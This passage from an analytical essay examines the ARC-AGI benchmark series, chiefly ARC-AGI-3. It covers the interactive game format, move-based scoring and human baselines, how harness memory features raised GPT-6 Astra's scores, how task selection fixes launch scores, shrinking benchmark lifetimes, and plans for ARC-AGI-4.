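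If models reach correct answers through surface rules, high scores overstate how far they have caught up with people. The overstatement was about 20 points for o3 on ConceptARC, and it is probably much smaller for the leading models of 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, where several score 98.5%. If their shortcuts failed about 45% of the time, as o3's did, these models could have used shortcuts on only about 3% of the tasks, or perhaps 7% given two independent attempts. Newer models must therefore use shortcuts less often or have found shortcuts that rarely fail. Testing each rule on ten grids would help distinguish these possibilities, because a shortcut that works on one grid is less likely to work on all ten, but Mondorf and colleagues tested only open models this way.

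## ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory between moves

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the solver all the evidence at once, while ARC-AGI-3 requires it to gather evidence by playing a small game and remember what it has learned. The leading models scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. Within six months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one piece of testing software and 99.9% with another that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Part of the rise therefore depends on how ARC Prize ran the test.

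### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a square, and then sees the result. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the official instructions say little more than that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its reply will carry over to the next turn.

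In the public game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover what both keys do, notice that the picture in the top left corner is the target, and reproduce it by turning the container the right way before dipping it.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes win it. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. ARC Prize checked that a program making a million random moves couldn't beat these later levels. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and anything close to an existing video game.

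ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so a score on the public set isn't comparable with one on a hidden set.

### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the model's number of moves with a human baseline:

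$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{model's moves}}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Only moves that affect the game count, so the time a model spends thinking between them doesn't lower its score. Squaring the ratio penalises players that try everything until something works. To save money, ARC Prize also stops official runs at about five times the human number of moves, so on the leaderboard the model that needed 100 would probably run out of moves and score zero.

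Later levels count for more. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth about 5% of the game's score and the last about 29%. The final score is the average over all games.

A player has to finish each level to reach the next, so small gains in reliability can produce large gains in score. Suppose a model playing a six-level game has the same chance of clearing each level, matches the human baseline whenever it succeeds, and stops at its first failure.

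| Chance of clearing each level | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 1% | 9% | 40% | 64% | 96% |

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI. The 100% means that for each game, at least two members of the public, usually out of about ten who tried it, finished every level. ARC Prize revised or discarded games that didn't pass this test, so the 100% results from how it selected the games, as it did for ARC-AGI-2.

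Individual testers often got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. All 10 people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

OpenAI used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. This can be higher than the share of finished games because players who get stuck still earn credit for the levels they completed. The average tester would presumably score lower on the harder hidden games. The 48% is the better figure to compare with one model's public-set score.

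ARC Prize has also changed the baseline, which at launch was the second-lowest number of moves that any tester had needed to complete a level. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put that number out of reach, so ARC Prize switched to the median among the people who completed the level. The new baseline still leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize also raised the most a model can earn on one level from 100% to 115%, so very efficient play on one level can make up for a weaker result on another.

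The different launch scores are consistent. The 0.26% in the announcement matches GPT-5.4's score, and *ARC-AGI-3* also lists 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for xAI's Grok 4.20. ARC Prize estimates that the later change in scoring raised results by about half a point, which is more than any of these models had scored. The differences between the models' scores mean very little. Over 55 six-level games, completing one first level at the baseline adds about 0.09 points, so 0.26% is equivalent to three first levels.

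In an earlier competition, in August 2025, a small neural network did better by trial and error than the language models of early 2026. It used no language model, learned which moves would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden preview games. The games and conditions were different, but the result suggests that the language models' much greater knowledge was helping them little.

### How the early models failed

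ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at how two slightly later models played. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare 160 replays against these strategies, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model noticed what a key did but never worked out its purpose in the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two to copy the target picture, and it scored 0%.

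The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. They based a theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance and wasted moves testing that theory. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks.

In other cases a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the error. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

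The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory early and stuck to it, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, a game where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize took all this as evidence that the models couldn't turn observations into a working theory of the game. But GPT-5.5 may have kept reopening settled questions because it couldn't remember the reasoning behind its earlier moves. Memory loss is a weaker explanation for mistaking a new game for Breakout, or for Opus 4.7's tendency to stick with a bad theory.

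### What GPT-5.6 lost after every move

The low scores looked stranger in July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. The model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous" beside these achievements. On the general-factor view, a model this strong elsewhere should have done much better.

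OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the harness, the software that passes the model its observations and carries out its moves. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans and conclusions behind them. In cd82, for example, this record might show that the model had rotated the container three times, but not why.

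The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record grew past 175,000 characters. A single picture of the game has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record could hold about 40 pictures. A player 60 moves into a game could no longer see how it had started.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it.

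| GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and history summarised | 38.3% |
| Average human tester, OpenAI's estimate | 48% |

The model also wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says this is because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch before every move. GPT-5.6 now finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

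This is strong evidence that the harness had lowered GPT-5.6's score, because the model and the games stayed the same. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but the effect was even larger in ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI didn't publish a score for each setting, so the effect of each is unknown. With both, GPT-5.6 still scored ten points below the average tester.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* misleadingly compared GPT-5.6's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored on the semi-private games. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so its 38.3% doesn't establish that it plays better than Opus 5.

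### GPT-6 Astra with and without memory

By September 2026, ARC Prize was using two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for OpenAI means keeping the private reasoning and summarising long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private set for both harnesses, with the total cost of each run.

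| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, with memory features | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, with memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
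| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points without the memory features but less than one point with them. In the Standard harness, Astra probably used much of the extra reasoning to recover conclusions it had reached on earlier moves. More reasoning per move also made the runs cheaper overall, presumably because Astra wasted fewer moves.

The bottom row, with reasoning effort set to "none", is harder to explain. There should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the memory features still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Either the summarised history matters more than the retained reasoning, or the setting leaves some hidden reasoning in place. In the Standard harness, "none" also scored twice as high as "low". When Astra couldn't reason privately, it may have written its working in its visible replies, which the harness carries forward.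 ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation.

The 96.7% score doesn't mean that a base model could play these games, because Astra at "none" is still a model that OpenAI trained to reason. It can also spread its reasoning over many moves, as long as it keeps what it learns.

Astra's notes suggest that it was turning observations into rules, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates and the direction it was facing, and recorded that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding paths, then added others for handling combat, tracking moving patrols and comparing its predictions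 with what appeared on the screen.

With its memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in number of moves. The result is stronger because the baseline includes only people who completed the level. People were still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished.

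### Scores by December 2026

Other companies' models soon scored nearly as high. The table combines ARC Prize's running results with the Standard scores that Faisal reports from the December announcement. All the scores are for the semi-private games.

| Model | Date listed | Standard harness | With memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
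| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The memory features add 48 points to Gemini 4 Argon's score but only about 17 to that of Claude Fable 5.2, which leads in the Standard harness. Fable may be better at writing notes to itself. With the features, the four newest models score within three points of one another, so the test now separates them only when it restricts their memory.

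Many other models still do badly. Of the 19 models or model families with ARC-AGI-3 scores in ARC Prize's results from July to November, ten scored about 10% or less, seven scored above 70%, and only two fell in between. ARC Prize saw a similar split within games. Once a leading model worked out a game's mechanics, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

Tufa Labs won the offline competition with 72.56%, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Faisal doesn't describe the winning system, but ARC Prize described The Duck, the team's leading entry from June. It ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, which played by writing and running Python. The Duck dropped its oldest messages to save space, much as the official harness had done with GPT-5.6, but it could also store the game's state in Python variables. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse,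 and that the gains came from better base models and from showing the model the board as a picture.

Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for papers. They gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. Their method and The Duck both let a model store information outside its limited context.

### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize had a good reason to start with a bare harness. Someone who has played the games can build their own understanding into the software around a model, and the score then reflects the designer's intelligence as well as the model's. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also wanted to test every company's model under the same conditions, and argued that a future general intelligence shouldn't need outside help with an unfamiliar game.

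For its main evidence, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but it stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses help on games their designers have seen, but that the gains don't carry over to new ones.

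The example supports only the weaker conclusion that the Duke harness carried over to some new games and not to others. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the 97.1% is a success on an unseen game. People also struggled with bp35, which 2 of 14 finished, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87.

OpenAI argued that no test measures a model entirely by itself, because every harness involves choices about what the model keeps. Its two settings were part of ordinary products and contained nothing about ARC-AGI-3. Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings make companies harder to compare, but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the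 cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

It is harder to tell whether AVO, a coding agent from NVIDIA (2026), is general-purpose or built for the games. NVIDIA had already used it to speed up low-level programs for its chips. It has a lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. With Opus 5 as its model, it completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA says it changed only the evaluation and the tools that connect the agent to its task. If so, AVO is a general-purpose system, unless those tools contain knowledge about the games.

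NVIDIA presents this as a rise from a 30% baseline. That figure matches Opus 5's semi-private score, so some of the 70-point difference probably comes from the public games being easier. A test on the hidden games would be much more informative, since ARC Prize doesn't count public scores as evidence of progress.

ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code. But they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the memory features bring a model closer to the conditions people played under. AVO and PRO-LONG go well beyond those conditions. The Provider Adapter score is therefore the fairer of ARC Prize's two scores for comparing models with people. The Standard score is still useful for measuring how well a model can decide what to write down.

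### Better models, restored memory and practice

The memory features can't account for most of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9%. Without them, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 on the semi-private games, in tests eight weeks apart. Adding the features raised Astra's score by another 37 points. With the same features, GPT-5.6 reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, so it would not have come close to Astra on the semi-private ones.

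Memory was a missing ingredient only in the sense that models need it to play well. OpenAI's models already had it in ordinary use, but the test's software removed it, so GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% understated what the model could do. Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 did not reach the level of the average tester, so the missing memory explains only part of its weakness. It was much further behind people at exploring a new game than one would guess from its mathematical ability.

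Astra closed that gap quickly, which fits threshold catch-up because small gains in reliability add many points on this test. The split between models below 10% and models above 70% also fits. As with ARC-AGI-1's steep curve, though, a mechanism or kind of training that only some developers had added could produce much the same pattern.

Opus 5 may have been trained specifically for such games. ARC Prize holds that models' reasoning is still tied to what they have practised, and Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored about the same. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

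Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

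Practice on similar games therefore probably explains part of Opus 5's lead. It explains GPT-6 Astra's score less fully, because Astra more than doubled Opus 5's score in the Standard harness on games that ARC Prize had designed to differ from the public ones. But OpenAI could also have generated a wide range of practice games. Measuring how much of Astra's skill depends on such practice would require a test like Witness, with mechanics that no developer had prepared for.

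## What a new test's low scores can show

The leading models at first scored near zero on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. How much those scores show about the models depends on how the designers chose the tasks. If they kept only tasks that models failed, the first scores would be near zero no matter how capable the models were.

### How choosing tasks can fix the score

Suppose designers write 200 puzzles, and people can solve 180 of them. The designers keep only those of the 180 that the best current model can't solve.

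| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people can solve | 180 | 180 |
| Of these, puzzles the model also solves | 40 | 160 |
| Puzzles kept for the test | 140 | 20 |
| Model's score at launch | 0% | 0% |

Both models score 0%, although the stronger one solved four times as many of the original puzzles. The designers would have to write seven times as many puzzles for the stronger model as for the weaker one to fill a test of the same size. The number of puzzles they threw away because a model solved them is therefore a better guide to that model's ability than its score.

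Real filters are imperfect. A model that solves a puzzle half the time may fail it during selection and solve it later, and one company's model may solve a puzzle that another's cannot. The questions in Humanity's First Exam were built from ones that some model had got wrong, yet the best models answered nearly all of them correctly. Filtering on one model's failures would therefore not explain why models from four companies all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Either the designers filtered against all of them or the models shared a weakness.

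### How far the designers used models

Chollet and colleagues describe a selection rule for ARC-AGI-2 that requires at least two people to have solved each task and doesn't depend on model results. But model failures did influence how the tasks were written. ARC Prize said at the launch that it had studied where reasoning systems failed and had designed new tasks to challenge them.

The podcast notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *ARC Prize v2 Launch! (Francois Chollet and Mike Knoop)* (2025) go further and call the tasks "adversarially selected so that frontier reasoning models can't solve them," but the evidence suggests the selection was less strict. ARC Prize used tasks carried over from ARC-AGI-1 to estimate o3-preview's score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 4%, or 15 to 20% with very high compute, so the new test must have included some tasks that o3-preview could solve. Work on ARC-AGI-2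 also began about three years before the first reasoning models came out, so the designers can't have designed the earliest tasks to defeat those models.

A game qualified for ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two of about ten people finished every level. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, automated checks also rejected levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135. It released some games early so that trials with AI could guide the design, but it didn't discard every game that AI could beat. Two outside teams built software that enabled models to solve all three public preview games, and those games stayed in the public set.

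Both tests therefore had a documented filter against blind search but not against language models. Search programs did badly partly because of that filter. The program that won the 2020 contest scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 but 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, from which ARC Prize had removed the tasks that the 2020 entries solved. ARC-AGI-2 was also partly built around known weaknesses of language models. ARC-AGI-3 started more from a theory that an agent needs to explore, model its surroundings, set goals and plan, so its low scores are better evidence that the designers had uncovered a weakness.

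Designers can also choose a format that puts models at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributes models' low scores to a test that "strips away their biggest advantages." Language models are strongest where they can use words and factual knowledge. Chollet leaves both out on principle, which guarantees that a model will do worse on his tests than on most others.

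### The residual gap and the stopping rule

ARC Prize defends the series as a way to find what models can't yet do. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence. It defines such intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The gap changes as models improve because it excludes whatever they have already mastered. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that ARC Prize planned a new test every year through a fifth version, each aimed at the largest remaining gap.

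Selection also can't produce a gap between people and AI unless the model fails some puzzles that people can solve. If the model in the invented example had solved all 180 puzzles, the designers would have had none to use. Chollet made this argument about ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's analysis of o3. He took the test as proof that people could still write tasks that require no expert knowledge but that AI fails. By the same reasoning, he held that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

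This answers the charge that the low scores are only an artefact of selection, but it doesn't show how wide the gap is or what causes it. Someone could build the opposite test from competition mathematics problems that models solve and most people don't, and people would score near zero. Chollet could fairly reply that those people lack training rather than intelligence, and that his tests need no training. But a defender of the general-factor view could say something similar about models that were never trained on interactive games that come without instructions.

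The stopping rule also depends on what counts as easy. If only one person in five can finish a game, there is still a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it. ARC-AGI-3 could therefore include games that most people can't complete, and more than half of the recorded attempts at its public games failed.

The designers have also moved to tasks that take people longer. ARC-AGI-2 requires more deliberate thought than ARC-AGI-1, and the median successful attempt at a game in ARC-AGI-3 took 8.1 minutes. A game has several levels, so its time is only loosely comparable with the time for a task in the earlier tests. Still, if designers need longer tasks each time to find something models can't do, quick and easy examples are probably running out. A record of how hard they had to search would show the gap between people and models narrowing, whereas the stopping rule can show only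 that it has closed.

When ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it wrote of the gap between humans and AI that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," as The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* reports. After the gap on that test closed, ARC Prize declined in September 2026 to call GPT-6 Astra general intelligence, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and the real world often doesn't. It had warned at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so its standard hadn't changed. But a reader should not treat a low score as strong evidence about general intelligence and a high one as no evidence.

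### Five years, thirteen months, five months

Each test lasted a much shorter time than the one before. How much shorter depends on what counts as solving it.

| Time from release until | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a model passed the average tester | 5 years | 11 months | 5 months |
| a hosted model reached 85% in any official setup | 5 years | 13 months | 5 months |
| a hosted model reached 85% without memory features | same | same | not within 8 months |
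| an offline competition entry reached 85% | not within 5 years | 20 months | not within 8 months |

Counting results on the public games would make ARC-AGI-3's useful life even shorter. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) described software that has a model write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. They ran every game with Claude Opus 4.8, reran those scoring below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the better result. That same month, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the hidden games.

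Some of the shortening is what one would expect if general ability grows and each test has a threshold:

$$\text{lifetime} \approx \frac{\text{ability needed} - \text{ability at launch}}{\text{ability gained per year}}$$

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained ability about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. If the earlier pace had held since 2019, models would have gained about 2 units during ARC-AGI-1's five years. At the later pace, the same gain would take about three years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted just over one year, so the faster pace explains only part of the difference in how long the two tests lasted.

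How capable models were when each test came out explains some of the rest. ARC-AGI-1 came out before GPT-3, when models were far from solving it. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 three months after o3-preview had nearly solved ARC-AGI-1, and released ARC-AGI-3 when the best models had reached about 85% on ARC-AGI-2. If a foundation releases a new test whenever models are close to solving the old one, each new test will tend to start closer to the models' current ability.

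Attention and money also increased. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams. By 2026 the prizes came to $2 million, and Faisal counts 8,466 teams across two contests. When it announced the 2024 winners, ARC Prize (2024) said it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI, and had heard from several large companies with internal projects. None of this shows how much targeted work contributed to any particular score, but early scores, from when few people worked on the test, are a poor baseline for later ones.

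The tests' shrinking lifetimes therefore fit both views. Models may be passing thresholds faster, as the general-factor view holds, or developers may be getting quicker at supplying whatever the latest test requires, as the second form of the missing-ingredient view holds. The shrinking lifetimes make it harder to argue that each test requires a rare conceptual breakthrough, since developers would have had to find two in the eighteen months between the release of ARC-AGI-2 and Astra's 99.9% score.

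### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts are more useful than explanations offered afterwards, provided they could have turned out wrong.

| Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | Wrong: o3-preview scored 87.5% six months later |
| June 2024 | Optimists whom Patel cited expected reasoning training and test-time compute to supply what models lacked within a couple of years | Right about the method, and too slow for ARC-AGI-1 |
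| December 2024 | Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | Right: the released o3 scored 3% |
| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize expected people to keep an advantage in number of moves on ARC-AGI-3 | Wrong: GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level |
| April 2026 | ARC Prize expected the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside companies' own products | Plausible, but hard to trace |
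| July 2026 | The Algorithmic Bridge extended the trend and got a saturated ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year | Right with memory features; 81.2% without them |

Chollet based his forecast for o3 on early trials, and nobody published a full high-compute run. The high-compute versions of the released models failed to answer most of the tasks, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. ARC Prize estimated that the preview model would score 15 to 20%, which is still below the 30% in Chollet's forecast. Chollet also expected a smart person to score over 95% without training. He and his colleagues found that people's scores varied considerably, but they don't report how many people scored that high.

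ARC Prize's mistake about the number of moves is more informative because it concerned how AI and people differ, not just whether models would fail at first. ARC Prize acknowledged in September that only brute-force methods still needed much more exploration than people. If models reasoned only from practised patterns, we would expect them to need more trial and error on games designed to be new, unless developers had trained them on many similar games.

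The Algorithmic Bridge extrapolated from a record of 7.8%, with some irony about people who extend lines on charts. The date it predicted was, if anything, too cautious for models with memory features. It also argued that reaching 50% now depended on scaffolding, the software around the model, rather than on greater intelligence. This was less accurate, since GPT-5.6 stayed well short of 50% even with its memory restored, while Astra passed 50% in the Standard harness.

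At one point after the launch of ARC-AGI-2, traders on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, gave a 46% chance that an open system would reach the 85% required in the offline contest (*Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*). ARC Prize announced Yi-Chia Chen's score of 91.25% less than a month before the deadline. EconoTimes calls the award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. ARC Prize had guaranteed a payout for 2026 whatever the top score, but Chen would also have qualified under the old rule. A single forecast near even odds is weak evidence about the traders' judgement.

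Some of ARC Prize's predictions are hard to score. On its ARC-AGI-2 page, it said that more computation alone would not be enough, and that AI would match people's efficiency only with new adaptation methods or new kinds of system. GPT-5.5 later closed the gap in cost, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the model for anyone to tell whether it uses the kind of new method ARC Prize had in mind.

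The designers have been better at predicting that current models will fail a new test than at predicting how long the failures will last. The first prediction should be fairly easy for people who study models' weaknesses before writing a test. The second depends on why the models fail, and the two views disagree about that.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap," with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself.

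ARC Prize says leading AI can now work exhaustively through open problems, but only once people have stated them precisely. Its examples are OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. A defender of the general-factor view could object that such proofs already contain new ideas. To measure a separate gap, ARC-AGI-4 would need tasks that require the solver to decide what the problem is or come up with a concept that nobody has supplied.

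Scoring such tasks will be difficult. If a program can check the answers, developers can use the same kind of check to train reasoning models, as they did for mathematics and coding. If people judge the answers, the scores will depend on the judges. ARC Prize will also need to show that ordinary people can do the tasks, and most of them may not find it easy to invent something on demand.

A low score at launch would fit every view, so it should count for none of them. More useful evidence could come from models whose training ended before the format became public:

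- On the general-factor view, the strongest of these models elsewhere should also do best on ARC-AGI-4. Later models should improve about as fast as they do on other tests of similar difficulty, without special practice.
- If reasoning models have already acquired the missing ingredient, the older ones should improve when testers give them more time to reason and a working memory. Base models should gain little.
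- If something is still missing, the older models should stay near the bottom however strong they are elsewhere and however long they reason. Scores should rise only after developers train on similar tasks or find a new method, and training on similar tasks should help much less on invention tasks in an unfamiliar format.

The first comparison will fail if every older model scores close to zero, because the test then can't rank them. ARC Prize could avoid this by including some easier tasks and giving credit for partial solutions. It could also publish how many candidate tasks it rejected because models had solved them, which would show how hard the designers had to look for tasks that models couldn't solve.
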